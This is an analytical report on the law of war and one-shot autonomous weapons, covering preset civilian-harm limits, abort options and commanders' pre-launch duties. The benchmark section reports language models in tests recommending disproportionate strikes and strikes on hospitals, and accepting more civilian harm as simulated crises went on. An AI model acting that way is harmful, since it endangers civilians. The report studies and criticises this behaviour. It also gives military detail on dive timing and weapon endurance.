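In Zając's first proposal, a commander who understands the wider plan sets a limit for one particular target instead of using the grades. For example, a colonel might decide that destroying a command post justifies at most three civilian casualties. In setting that limit, the colonel assesses the military advantage and decides how much harm would be excessive. The weapon then estimates the civilian casualties and strikes only if the estimate is three or lower.

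Pilots often work this way already, because they know much less than their commanders about why a target matters. Zając concludes that replacing the pilot with a machine makes no moral difference. He relies on the legal scholar Homayounnejad, who argues that junior personnel shouldn't halt such an attack on their own initiative unless the harm would be extreme or unconscionable. Unlike a pilot, though, the weapon can't recognise an unforeseen extreme case that its rule doesn't cover.

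This is the easiest preset rule to defend, because the commander judges a known object in a known situation and the judgment has to hold only for a short time. But it doesn't help much with the weapons critics worry about most, because the Pentagon would class a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person has chosen the particular target.

### A "price tag" for a class of targets

For weapons that search for their own targets, Zając proposes setting one limit on civilian harm for a whole class of targets, such as tanks in one sector of the front. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian lives it is worth sacrificing to destroy a typical tank there, a figure he calls a "price tag". The staff would supply the value of a typical tank and the resulting limit. The weapon would recognise a tank, estimate the civilian harm from attacking it and compare that estimate with the limit.

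The proposal assumes that destroying a working tank nearly always brings some advantage. Zając would base the limit on that minimum advantage and ignore any further value, since the weapon can't detect it. He therefore expects these weapons to be more cautious than a pilot.

Suppose the staff set the limit at 2 casualties. The table shows what the weapon would do and what a commander who knew the full situation might decide.

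| Situation | Estimated casualties | Weapon | Informed commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working tank in an ordinary position | 1 | Strikes | Would probably strike |
| Working tank in an ordinary position | 4 | Does not strike | Would probably not strike |
| Working tank covering the only bridge by which 300 encircled soldiers can escape | 4 | Does not strike | Might well strike |
| Tank that its crew has abandoned | 1 | Strikes | Would probably not strike |

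The limit gives the wrong answer in the last two rows. At the bridge, the attacker loses a military opportunity and perhaps many soldiers, but not attacking doesn't break the proportionality rule. At the abandoned tank, a civilian dies for almost no military advantage. Zając's margin of caution works when a tank is worth more than the staff assumed, but not when it is worth less.

Staff could make the rule more sensitive to circumstances. Homayounnejad suggests adjusting a target's value according to how many others have already been destroyed, or whether tanks appear alone or in groups. A weapon's camera can detect whether tanks are in a group, but the weapon needs an outside report of how many other targets have been destroyed. Its camera also can't show that the commander has chosen another road.

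A limit on each strike also doesn't cap total casualties. If 300 weapons each caused 2 casualties, 600 people would be dead or injured even if every weapon stayed within its limit. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article on software that advises commanders, warns that relying too much on computational models could make civilian harm seem normal. The danger seems at least as great with a preset limit, because staff could come to treat it as an allowance. They could guard against this by keeping a running total and lowering the limit as the total rises, provided they learn how many casualties the strikes caused.

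### Abandoned equipment

Zając accepts that a weapon will probably fail to recognise some abandoned or broken-down tanks. Striking one could even deprive the attacker's side of a useful capture. He replies that people make this mistake too, especially when they have only seconds to decide, and that destroying an abandoned tank at least prevents the enemy from recovering it. That is a real but small advantage, and it is hard to see how it could justify a death.

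His other reply is that commanders must allow for the error when they set the limit. One simple way to do this is to reduce the limit in line with the share of tanks that still work. Suppose a commander would accept at most 2 casualties for each working tank destroyed, and a share $w$ of the tanks in the sector are in working order. If the weapon can't tell working tanks from abandoned ones, and civilians are equally close to both, the limit $L$ should satisfy

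$$L \le 2 \times w$$

If 70 percent of the tanks work, the result is 1.4, so the highest whole number the staff could use is 1. If only 40 percent work, the result is 0.8 and the limit falls to zero.

This keeps the total civilian harm, relative to the total military advantage, within what the commander would accept, and it fits a rule based on the advantage expected before an attack. But it does not protect a person standing beside an empty tank. Residents may also be more likely to approach a tank once its crew has left, in which case even the reduced limit would be too high.

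One-shot weapons can make the problem worse as a battle continues. A weapon that destroys a tank may be unable to report it, so the next one may attack the wreck. Each success lowers the share of tanks that still work, so a preset limit on civilian harm that was reasonable at first could be too high days later.

A limit of zero civilian harm avoids having to weigh harm against military advantage. If the weapon may strike only when it expects negligible civilian harm, misjudging the tank's value can't make the harm excessive. Zając thinks such weapons would still be useful at sea, in the air and in some empty areas on land. But the rule would still depend on the harm estimate, which can miss people indoors.

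### Wagner's objection that values change

The legal scholar Markus Wagner wrote in 2014 that it is impossible to determine in advance what destroying a radar is worth "at a particular moment". Zając agrees if Wagner means that nobody can value a radar without knowing the war it is used in. But if Wagner means that nobody can do so even an hour before the attack, Zając says that this would also rule out artillery and torpedoes, which take time to reach their targets.

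Zając's reply shows that a delay doesn't by itself make the judgment invalid, but it is less convincing when the judgment covers a class of targets. A torpedo crew usually knows which ship it is attacking and can judge what sinking it would achieve. The staff who set a price tag don't know which tank the weapon will find, so they lack information about the target itself as well as about what may change before impact. The objection is therefore weak against limits for named targets but remains serious for price tags above zero.

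Wagner adds in *Autonomy in the Battlespace* (2012) that the answer depends on who weighs the civilian harm against the military advantage. His example is a general who watched two hours of live video and then ordered the destruction of a compound with civilians inside. The general reasoned that the civilians should have realised the compound was a target, since armed insurgents were openly going in and out. Wagner finds this reasoning debatable at the very least, and asks whose analysis programmers should turn into code if a senior general can apply the law in this way.

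Zając would have competent lawyers, ethicists and commanders set the limits on civilian harm together. He compares these limits to the rules doctors use to decide whom to treat first in an emergency, or those officials used to distribute COVID vaccines. Few people would prefer each local doctor to improvise. The comparison supports writing rules in advance, but it is less useful for deciding what they should contain. Vaccine rules distribute a benefit among people who might all receive it, and lives saved are a natural common measure. Limits on civilian harm permit killing some people for military advantage, which is a different kind of gain.

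Other people can read a written limit and object to it before anyone dies, which is an advantage over the general's improvised reasoning. But if they don't object, an error in the limit affects every weapon that carries it, not just one compound as the general's error did.

### Amoroso and Doswald-Beck on the price of a life

Amoroso, whose division of the proportionality test Zając adopts, rejects putting a number on how many civilians a target is worth. He warns against trivialising the judgment by turning it into "a merely quantitative analysis". He cites Wagner's point and also Louise Doswald-Beck, who co-edited the Red Cross's study of customary law and wrote that "it is impossible to state that a factory is worth x civilians".

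Zając agrees that nobody can show that a target is worth exactly 241 civilians. But he thinks reasonable people would nearly always call 100 civilian deaths excessive for one tank, and would usually not call one death excessive. If even these broad judgments were impossible, commanders and courts couldn't apply the proportionality rule.

This reply defeats the claim that numbers have no place in the judgment, but it doesn't support a general system of preset limits. Reasonable people agree about 1 and 100 but may disagree about 5 or 10, so the argument justifies only limits near the bottom of the range. Even the agreement about 1 holds only in "most circumstances", which don't include the abandoned tank. Zając has also replaced Doswald-Beck's factory with a tank. A factory's value depends on what it makes, how much the enemy has in stock and whether other factories can replace it. That value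 probably varies far more from case to case than a tank's, so Doswald-Beck's objection largely stands for factories.

Amoroso also argues that a preset value for civilian harm leaves out differences between the civilians and objects at risk, and the indirect harm from damaged infrastructure. He would give some groups, such as children, more weight than others. Zając rejects this because it could encourage attackers to see other civilians as more acceptable victims. He is probably right not to rank lives. For infrastructure, Zając again relies on staff to mark the important sites in advance.

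A single number still can't represent every kind of harm the law covers. Zając allows for separate upper bounds on different kinds of damage, but Article 51(5)(b) also forbids harm that is excessive in combination. Suppose the limits are 1 death, 3 injuries and 2 destroyed homes. A strike expected to cause all of these would pass each check, although a commander might find the total excessive. The staff could add a rule for combinations, but they would have to decide how many injuries or destroyed homes count as much as a death.

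### Whether a machine could do the weighing itself

The legal scholar Noam Lubell and others hold that no machine can weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Wagner gives the usual reason, that machines are good at quantitative calculation while proportionality calls for qualitative judgment. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that people who rely on AI become less able to apply the law when statistical inference replaces qualitative judgments.

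Arkin considered letting a weapon learn from human decisions. But Zając doubts that lawyers and ethicists could supply enough correctly solved cases to train it, and he thinks the weapon would only imitate moral reasoning.

An imitation might be good enough in practice if it gave the right answers. Language models have improved greatly since these writers formed their views, so whether one can imitate the judgment is now partly an empirical question. Three recent tests come close to measuring this, but none does so directly.

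*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military rules. The best two, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, answered about 95 percent correctly. One sample question describes an attack likely to cause 15 civilian casualties for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm isn't excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model that knows the rule can choose this answer without deciding whether 15 casualties would be excessive, so the question doesn't test whether the model can apply the rule.

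Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *WARBENCH*, giving nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and asking for a course of action. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law at 92 percent of the points where a legal constraint applied. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 percent. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of violations across all the models, more than any other category. The leading models tended to make subtler errors than the small ones, such as misjudging proportionality when balancing several objectives.

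The result is impressive for models that were not trained as military lawyers, and stronger models have come out since, but the scoring limits what the result shows. Three military law experts turned the legal principles, including proportionality, into checklists, and three language models graded the answers against them. Li and colleagues confined the graders to the checklists because they consider language models weak at open-ended legal reasoning. The test therefore measures agreement with a preset rule, and anyone who doubts that a checklist can capture proportionality has reason to question the score. All three graders were also among the nine models tested.

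The small models, which are closer to what a munition could carry, did far worse. They complied between 31 and 38.5 percent of the time, and some recommended strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals have special protection. When Li and colleagues compressed the models to save memory, the weakest model's compliance rate fell from 31 to 7.5 percent. Even uncompressed, the small models took about half a minute per decision on a gaming laptop, though a loitering munition might have that much time.

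In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) estimated the harm from strikes ordered by three older models, which played the leaders of six countries in 90 simulated crises of 14 turns each. Drinkall gave every civilian or dual-use target a casualty value based on past attacks, such as 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The average value of strikes on these targets rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Across models, the average ranged from 17.6 for Gemini-2.5 to 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1.

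The models accepted more harm as the crisis went on, whereas a fixed limit would have stayed the same. This is relevant to the choice between a fixed limit and a model's own judgment, although Drinkall didn't set out to measure whether the harm was excessive. Some of the strikes were on purely civilian targets, which no military advantage could justify. Human commanders may also accept more harm over time, but the experiment had no human group for comparison.

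Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argue that tests in static conditions reveal little about military operations, where people work in a hierarchy and under time pressure. They report that American forces used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and they want militaries to test models together with their data, operators and command structure. For a one-shot weapon, the test would have to include the staff who set the limit, because they might ask a model for a number and accept it without much thought.

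In a more direct test, experienced commanders, military lawyers and people who investigate civilian harm would read the same cases and each state the highest number of civilian casualties they would accept. Researchers would give a model the same cases, then change one fact, such as by revealing that the tank's crew had fled, and check whether its answer changed as the experts' did. The spread among the experts would be as informative as the model's score. If their limits for a working tank ranged from 0 to 20, a model that answered 5 would match some of them, but an army would still have to explain why it had chosen 5.

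## Whether a one-shot weapon can choose another option or call off its attack

An attacker who finds civilians beside an enemy tank can move the aimpoint, wait for the civilians to leave, or look for a different tank. The law of war requires attackers to consider such alternatives and to call off an attack once it becomes clear that it would be unlawful. Critics say that a one-shot autonomous weapon can do neither, and some options do disappear at launch. But others can stay open until a few seconds before impact, which is later than for an unguided bomb dropped by a pilot.

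### Which options remain after launch

The table compares a one-shot autonomous weapon with a reusable armed drone and a crewed aircraft. "In flight" means the option can still change after launch or take-off, if the designers allowed for it.

| Option | One-shot autonomous weapon | Reusable armed drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another weapon | Fixed at launch; needs another platform | In flight, if it carries several types | In flight, usually with more types |
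| Another aimpoint | In flight | In flight | In flight |
| Another angle or direction | In flight | In flight | In flight, but may expose the crew to fire |
| Another target | In flight, within the loaded target profiles and search area | In flight | In flight |
| Waiting for some minutes | In flight, until the fuel or battery runs out | In flight, but it must keep enough for the return | In flight, but it must keep enough for the return |
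| Another time of day | Usually fixed at launch | Can go home and fly again | Can go home and fly again |
| A warning | Before launch, or from another platform | Possible from the air | Possible from the air |
| No attack | In flight, usually at the cost of the weapon | In flight; it brings its munitions home | In flight; it brings its munitions home |

It is harder to warn civilians effectively about a weapon that searches for its own target. Additional Protocol I requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit it. Military planners can warn a whole district before launch, but they can't say which vehicle the weapon will hit, or when. The ICRC believes that an attacker may have to use another weapon if the autonomous one would make an effective warning impossible and the other would not.

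The angle of the dive affects where a miss lands. A weapon that flies 3 metres too high will land about 11 metres beyond the target in a 15-degree dive, but less than 1 metre beyond it in a 75-degree dive. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), which makes the radar-hunting Harpy and the smaller Mini Harpy, says the Mini Harpy can attack at any angle from shallow to vertical. Palladyne AI's *Harpy Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, a product page from IAI's American partner, describes shallow and steep dives from any direction. IAI's *Harpy* (2025), a sales brochure, presents the vertical dive as making the weapon more lethal. A programmer would have to add a rule for choosing the angle to protect bystanders.

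Choosing between targets is easier to automate than weighing civilian harm against military advantage. If destroying either of two tanks would bring about the same military advantage, the weapon only has to compare the civilian harm expected from each strike. Sari points out that this choice arises after activation, once the weapon has found several possible targets, so operators can't fully meet in advance their duty to pick the target whose attack would endanger civilians least.

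A one-shot weapon can cause less harm if it surveys the available targets before it strikes. Suppose there are four similar tanks in an area, with estimates of 2, 0, 1 and 3 casualties, and the preset harm limit is 2. If the weapon is equally likely to find any of them first and attacks the first one within the limit, it will cause an estimated 1 casualty on average. If it surveys all four first, it can choose the one with an estimate of 0. But the survey takes time, and the tanks may move before it ends.

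The table makes the reusable platforms look slightly better than they are. Once a pilot releases a bomb, few choices remain unless somebody can redirect it. An unguided bomb dropped from 5,000 metres falls for about half a minute, and nobody can call it back. A loitering munition with a working abort function could turn away during most of the last half minute before impact.

### Ten seconds at 370 km/h

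IAI's *Mini Harpy* (2025), another brochure, gives the weapon a speed of 200 knots, or about 370 km/h. That is 103 metres per second. If a munition flying at this speed recognises its target at 1,000 metres and heads straight for it, the time to impact is

$$t = \frac{1000\ \text{m}}{103\ \text{m/s}} \approx 9.7\ \text{s}$$

The last few seconds are no use for deciding, because the weapon needs them to turn away. Suppose it must miss the target by 100 metres and can accelerate sideways at twice the acceleration of gravity, or 19.6 m/s². (Both numbers are invented.) The turn takes

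$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 100}{19.6}} \approx 3.2\ \text{s}$$

| Distance at recognition | Time to impact | Time left for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 4.9 s | 1.7 s |
| 1,000 m | 9.7 s | 6.5 s |
| 3,000 m | 29.2 s | 26.0 s |

Software that checks ten images a second can check 65 in 6.5 seconds. A person watching over a radio link has to receive the video, notice a child in it, and send the order to abort. If that takes 7 seconds, the order will arrive half a second too late.

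Much can also change on the ground during the dive. In 9.7 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 135 metres, so a car near the target at impact may have been outside the camera's view when the dive began. A pedestrian covers about 14 metres, enough to step out of a doorway and reach the target.

The 65 images all show the target from nearly the same direction, which limits their usefulness. They can reveal somebody walking towards the target but not a red cross on the far side of a lorry.

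Slower weapons allow more time. IAI's Rotem L, a small quadcopter that carries two grenades, dives at about 90 km/h, so it would take 40 seconds to cover the same kilometre.

### What circling adds, and what uses it up

A weapon that breaks off its attack and comes round again views the target from another side and at a later time. If the road beside a tank is empty half the time, and each pass is independent of the last, the chance that the road is empty on at least one of five passes is 97 percent. Making more passes can help avoid harming people who are travelling through, but not a family living next to the target.

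It is hard to establish how long a weapon can circle, even when it is on sale. The Mini Harpy's brochure lists an endurance of one hour, while IAI's product page lists at least 80 minutes. The defence publisher Janes reported a company figure of 120 minutes for a slightly lighter version.

With the lowest figure, flying 100 km to the search area at 370 km/h takes 16 minutes and leaves 44. If each circuit takes 4 minutes, the weapon has time for 11 looks. A reusable drone with the same speed and battery would have time for only 7, because it would have to save another 16 minutes for the flight home. Both numbers would probably be lower in practice, since flying at full speed is likely to drain the battery sooner and the weapon may spend most of its time finding a target.

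Other designs can wait much longer. According to Palladyne AI, the Harpy can stay in the air for up to nine hours. The Rotem L can fly for only about half an hour with its warhead, but it can land and watch from the ground for up to nine hours. Its larger successor, the Rotem Alpha, can watch from the ground for up to 24 hours.

A weapon that can stay in the air for a long time may still have little time to reconsider an attack. Janes quotes IAI's Boaz Levy as saying that the Mini Harpy was built for "fast-moving targets that 'blink' for a few seconds at a time". It circles until such a target appears and then destroys it within seconds, so most of the waiting happens before there is an attack to reconsider. Circling again might protect a passer-by, but the radar may have stopped transmitting and driven away by then.

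Designers have to decide in advance what the weapon does when it loses radio contact. An enemy can use a jammer to stop any weapon designed to break off its attack, but if the weapon continues, its operators can't abort the attack where jamming is heaviest. Russia's V2U reportedly keeps working after jamming cuts off radio control, when only its own software could abort an attack.

### What existing weapons can do

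In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) examined 24 loitering munitions on the market and found that makers advertise most of them as needing a person's approval to strike and letting the operator abort an attack over a two-way link. They treat the Harpy as an exception because people often describe it as an autonomous weapon.

The details come from *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023), a companion list by the same researchers. They worked from brochures, press releases, news reports and social media, and had not used the weapons or watched tests. They warn that a feature described in a brochure may never have reached the troops.

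The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb, not a loitering munition, but it raises the same questions. Its Israeli maker, Rafael, has added software that recognises targets. *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (C4ISRNET, 2019) includes an interview with Gideon Weiss, a marketing executive at the company, about what the bomb does if it can't find its assigned target.

| Weapon | Reported way to break off or switch | Trigger | Basis |
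|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Israel) | Aborts its dive and resumes circling | The radar stops emitting | Maker's statements, cited by Sari and by Watts and Bode |
| Harpy NG (Israel) | Attacks a secondary target or ditches in a chosen area | It can't find its designated target | Press report, cited by Watts and Bode |
| Chien Hsiang (Taiwan) | Aborts and resumes circling | The radar stops emitting | Press report, cited by Watts and Bode |
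| Mini Harpy (Israel) | Aborts and can attack again | An operator's command; unclear in autonomous mode | Maker's statements |
| SPICE-250 (Israel) | Aborts or takes a new target until a few seconds before impact | A command over the data link | Maker's executive, in C4ISRNET |
| Rotem L (Israel) | Flies back for reuse | An operator recalls it | Apparently the maker and trade press |

Nothing in the table comes from an independent test. The best-known example is the Harpy's ability to abort an attack. IAI's October 2025 brochure and current product page both describe the weapon as fully autonomous, but neither mentions this ability. A short sales document could easily leave out a feature that still exists, so the omission is a reason for caution but not evidence that IAI has removed the feature.

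If the descriptions are right, some one-shot weapons can call off an attack. The Harpy can do so without a human command, and the Harpy NG can even destroy itself without hitting anything. A weapon that breaks off still carries its warhead, so it needs a chosen area to ditch in. A 7 kg warhead that comes down in a street could still do harm. A Mini Harpy would need about a minute and a half to reach a safe area 10 km away, so its software would have to keep enough energy in reserve for that flight.

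According to Watts and Bode, IAI promises Mini Harpy operators control "up to the last moment" in the mode with a human in the loop, and says in its 2025 brochure that this helps to avoid collateral damage. IAI also sells a fully autonomous mode, which is more relevant to this report, but its material doesn't explain what, if anything, would make the weapon abort in that mode.

C4ISRNET reported that automatic selection of a secondary target might be added to the SPICE-250 in an upgrade if enough customers wanted it, which suggests that the bomb could not yet do this. Weiss's comment that engaging a secondary target was a question for the users' own policies and rules of engagement could give the impression that it already did. An operator normally assigns each bomb its target, so the upgrade would turn what the Pentagon would call a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

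The SPICE 250 ER is a later version with a jet engine. Defense Advancement's *Rafael Extends SPICE 250 Air-to-surface Munition Range with New Turbojet Engine* reports that a pilot or automated planning software can set the target type, location and manner of attack before or during the flight. So a change of target in flight doesn't necessarily mean that a person has reconsidered the attack.

The SPICE-250 sends video or still images back to the aircraft until impact, and the aircraft's bomb rack records them. Investigators could use such recordings to check whether an abort was possible and whether anyone had a reason to order one.

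The Rotem L comes closest to removing the problem. It destroys itself only if it strikes, and a soldier who finds no suitable target can recall it and use it later. But the soldier controls it from a tablet, so in this use it is a remotely controlled loitering munition. An autonomous weapon could do the same if its software flew it home whenever it found no target it was allowed to hit.

### An abort rule compared with reconsideration

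The Harpy aborts when a radar stops transmitting because it has lost the signal it homes in on, which has little to do with protecting civilians. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the Harpy would turn away if a school bus pulled up beside a radar that was still transmitting. And if the crew switched off the radar for a few minutes to escape attack, the Harpy would abort even though the radar was still a lawful target.

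Designers could write rules that protect civilians better. Besides forbidding a strike when the camera detects people nearby, they could make the weapon turn away if the match with the target profile gets worse as the picture gets sharper. Such rules would be valuable, but they work only for events that somebody foresaw and that a sensor can detect.

Reconsidering an attack means responding to a reason that wasn't listed in advance. Suppose a tank's crew climb out and wave a white shirt while the weapon is diving at the tank. A person watching the video would probably understand that they were surrendering. A weapon with a rule about pedestrians might turn away only because it detected people on foot, or might classify the crew as soldiers and continue. If a small munition could carry a current AI model that can interpret images, the model could well recognise the surrender without a specific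 rule.

Other reasons to call off an attack, such as a ceasefire that started five minutes ago, never appear on camera. Better onboard software won't solve this, because the weapon lacks the information. Someone who knows about the reason has to send the weapon a message.

An abort button doesn't guarantee that an operator will reconsider the attack either. An operator with a few seconds and a blurred picture may just confirm what the software has already selected. Bode and Watts worry that human control could become "more nominal than meaningful". A slow, cautious rule might sometimes protect civilians better than a hurried person. A person has the greatest advantage when there is time to look and the designers didn't expect the situation.

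Sari describes three ways to meet the duties that arise after activation. The weapon can send what it senses to people, who then make the judgment, but this slows the attack. Programmers can leave the judgment to the weapon, though Sari considers this beyond current systems. Or they can program the weapon to disengage as soon as it detects any risk to civilians or civilian objects.

Calling off the attack at any sign of risk is the most practical of these for a small munition without a link. This sets the harm limit at zero, and Sari acknowledges that it would make the weapon far less useful. Civilian objects are harder to avoid than civilians, because almost any target in a town has a house or a parked car nearby. An army could allow the weapon to damage a car, but then the limit would no longer be zero.

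In the ICRC's view, the duty to take all feasible precautions is not satisfied by a self-deactivation mechanism, a sensor-based fuze or instructions issued before the attack alone. It wants a person to be able to monitor the situation and deactivate an autonomous weapon in time. Where that isn't possible, it calls for a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose.

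The ICRC thinks an attacker may have to choose a weapon that allows a person to intervene if one is available and would reduce the danger to civilians. This is a reasonable reading of the duty to choose weapons with care, and it puts the responsibility on people who still have all the options in the table. Self-destruction is a much weaker safeguard because it limits how long a lost weapon stays dangerous but doesn't protect someone standing next to the target in the first minute.

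### Whether expendability favours striking or waiting

People who build and use expendable weapons have a reason to prefer a strike to an abort, because most such weapons are lost either way and a strike might at least destroy something. The staff who write a weapon's rules might want to avoid wasting it, and so might an operator who can abort the attack.

Zając gives an example of how soldiers reason about cost: a missile worth 80,000 dollars for a tank worth several million is "a good bargain". Suppose the tank is worth 4 million. On price alone, firing pays if the chance $p$ that the target is a working tank satisfies

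$$p \times 4{,}000{,}000 > 80{,}000, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 0.02$$

If a loitering munition of the same price is already in the air and can't come back, its cost no longer matters, because the army will lose it either way. If no better target remains, any chance above zero favours a strike. If the army can recover the munition, calling off the attack saves the 80,000 dollars and the threshold returns to 2 percent.

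Being able to recover the weapon therefore favours restraint, but only slightly when the weapon is cheap. A threshold of either 2 percent or zero would be disastrous for civilians. Their protection depends on how much weight the army gives to harming them, or on a firm rule that ignores the weapon's price.

The remaining battery probably matters more than the price. Early in a flight, the weapon can pass over a doubtful target and may still find a better one. In the last minute that chance is gone, and a human operator may be tempted to accept a target that looked too doubtful half an hour earlier. A fixed rule can avoid this by requiring the same confidence, such as 95 percent, until the battery is empty. But designers could also program the requirement to fall with the battery, so that the weapon would accept more doubtful targets late in the flight, as a human operator might.

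Expendable drones also arguably have an advantage, because they can fly lower, wait longer, and let the enemy fire first without risking a pilot's life. Zając notes that soldiers often destroy a tank because they fear it will kill them. A pilot faces a similar danger when circling over air defences for a second look.

The legal duty to verify a target covers only what is feasible, and Sari lists risk to the forces gathering the information among the factors an attacker may consider. If there is no crew to put at risk, the attacker largely loses that reason for checking less and may be legally required to check more.

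Having no crew on board gives one-shot weapons only a limited advantage. Reusable drones have no crew either, and their users don't lose a munition by aborting, though they may be less willing to risk an expensive aircraft. Troops on the ground can also still be in danger. In west Mosul, the planners hurried because snipers were threatening Iraqi soldiers nearby, and they would have faced the same pressure with a one-shot drone overhead.

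There is little evidence of how people act on these incentives. Zając's examples of soldiers are illustrative, not drawn from surveys. The features that makers advertise are indirect evidence, since they reflect what companies think will sell and reveal little about how often troops abort attacks. IAI lists "abort and re-attack" among the Mini Harpy's selling points, which suggests that customers will pay for the ability to hold back. The Harpy NG's ditching option suggests that some designers accept the loss of an unused weapon. However, Levy promoted the Mini Harpy partly on how quickly it strikes.

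Armies could learn more from their own flight records. If operators abort attacks on similar targets less often as the battery runs down, that would support the worry that they strike to avoid wasting the drone. The argument for expendable weapons would be stronger if crews of expendable drones took more second looks than pilots do under comparable fire.

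## Whether a commander can make the required judgments before launch

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply to critics that the law of war puts its duties on people, who can carry them out before launch, as they do with artillery. An officer checks the target, estimates the harm, decides that the attack is justified and gives the order to fire. If the same holds for a one-shot autonomous weapon, it doesn't matter that the weapon can't make these judgments and that nobody makes them after launch.

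Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. On this view, an autonomous weapon only executes a process, much as a shell follows the path set by its firing position. It isn't an agent, so it can't attack anyone in the legal sense, and the attacker is the commander who deploys it.

Weapons that nobody can call back are not new either. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes the analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace the problem to the first person who threw a rock in anger.

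The comparison with artillery is convincing about who bears responsibility, but less so about whether that person knew enough to make the required judgments, as the table shows.

| What the officer knows at launch | Shell fired at an enemy gun | Weapon sent to search for enemy guns |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The gun that an observer reported | Anything that matches the target profile |
| Place | One spot, give or take the aiming error | Anywhere in the search area |
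| Time | Within a minute or so | Any time until the fuel or battery runs out |
| People nearby | Whoever the observer can see there now | An estimate for every place where a match could occur |

An autonomous weapon that misidentifies its target may strike a place nobody has looked at, such as a farmyard, whereas a shell that misses usually lands near a place someone has considered.

Jensen borrows another comparison from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot attacks in bad weather and never sees the target. The pilot relies on a targeting cell that includes a lawyer, on the aircraft's computer and on the bomb's guidance system. So the person who releases the bomb may judge very little, and armed forces already accept this division of work. But in Ekelhof's example, somebody in the targeting cell had examined that particular target, which nobody has done when a weapon searches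 for targets on its own.

### The ICRC's test of every possible strike

The ICRC agrees with the defenders that people must make their judgments before activation. It reasons that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, and that by definition no person intervenes once an autonomous weapon is active.

It then requires whoever activates the weapon to ensure that every strike the weapon could carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for changes that a user could reasonably foresee. A one-shot weapon will carry out at most one of those strikes, but the user has to consider them all because nobody knows in advance which one it will be.

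Suppose there are four tanks in the area and the weapon is equally likely to find any of them. Striking any of the first three would hurt no civilians, but the fourth is beside a clinic, and striking it would hurt eight. The average is two civilian casualties. Under the ICRC's test, if eight casualties would be excessive, the commander may not launch unless the weapon can be kept away from the fourth tank, even if two would be acceptable. This seems right, because the absence of civilians near the other three tanks does not protect the people in the clinic.

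A staff can pass such a test only if there are few possibilities to consider, which is why the ICRC wants strict limits on how armies use these weapons. It would confine them to targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. It says a merchant ship is unlikely to have the same sonar signature as a submarine, whereas a utility truck that soldiers have taken over looks like the trucks in which civilians are fleeing. It would also limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and keep the weapons out of places where there are civilians or civilian objects.

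Earlier treaties contain limits of this kind. A 1907 convention required naval mines to become harmless when the side that laid them lost control. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts some weapons whose submunitions each seek out a single object, but only if the weapon has fewer than ten submunitions and they can destroy and deactivate themselves.

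### Why the search area matters

How much these limits achieve is partly a matter of arithmetic. Wood notes that some anti-tank weapons may mistake construction or farm machinery for armour, particularly those that listen for engines or feel for vibrations in the ground. Suppose that an area contains 2 such civilian lookalikes per square kilometre, and that a weapon wrongly accepts 1 percent of those it examines. (These numbers, like the others in this section, are invented.) If it examines every lookalike in an area of $A$ square kilometres and meets no real target first, the chance that it strikes one of them is

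$$P(\text{wrong strike}) = 1 - 0.99^{2A}$$

| Search area | Lookalikes | Chance of a wrong strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 2 | 2% |
| 5 km² | 10 | 10% |
| 25 km² | 50 | 39% |
| 100 km² | 200 | 87% |

The weapon is equally good in every row, so the difference comes entirely from the area that the commander chose.

A real tank in the area lowers the chance of a wrong strike, because the weapon may find the tank first and destroy itself attacking it. That chance falls from 39 to about 21 percent if there is exactly one tank in the 25 square kilometres, the weapon always recognises it, and the tank is equally likely to turn up at any point in the search. The danger is therefore greatest when the intelligence was wrong and there are no tanks in the area.

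Searching a small area does little to limit the risk of a wrong strike if the weapon waits over a busy road. Suppose the square kilometre has 2 lookalikes at the start and traffic brings in 10 more every hour. After five hours the weapon has examined 52, and the chance of a wrong strike has risen from 2 to 41 percent. Launching more weapons also raises the total risk. If an army sends 100 weapons to 100 separate square kilometres and none of them meets a tank, it should expect about two wrong strikes, even though each launch officer could truthfully report a risk of 2 percent.

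All this assumes that the weapon's errors are independent. If the lookalikes are all the same model of excavator, the weapon may reject every one or dive on the first. Commanders would need test results for the machinery people use in the area.

With no lookalikes, the risk in this example is zero regardless of the area, which is the argument for using such weapons far out at sea. On land, an army would have to know that the civilians had left.

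### Whether an expected mistake can be lawful

The ICRC says that activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. A 39 percent chance surely meets that description, but it is less clear whether a 2 percent chance does. No weapon could satisfy a duty to ensure that every possible strike is lawful, if that duty were taken literally, because it would leave no room for error. Elsewhere the ICRC asks only that a user be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack won't be indiscriminate. People can meet that standard, though the ICRC doesn't attach a figure to it.

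Wood disagrees even about mistakes the commander expects. In Wood's view, an anti-tank weapon might lawfully search for tanks among construction vehicles if destroying the enemy's armour is critical, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the risk to civilians isn't excessive.

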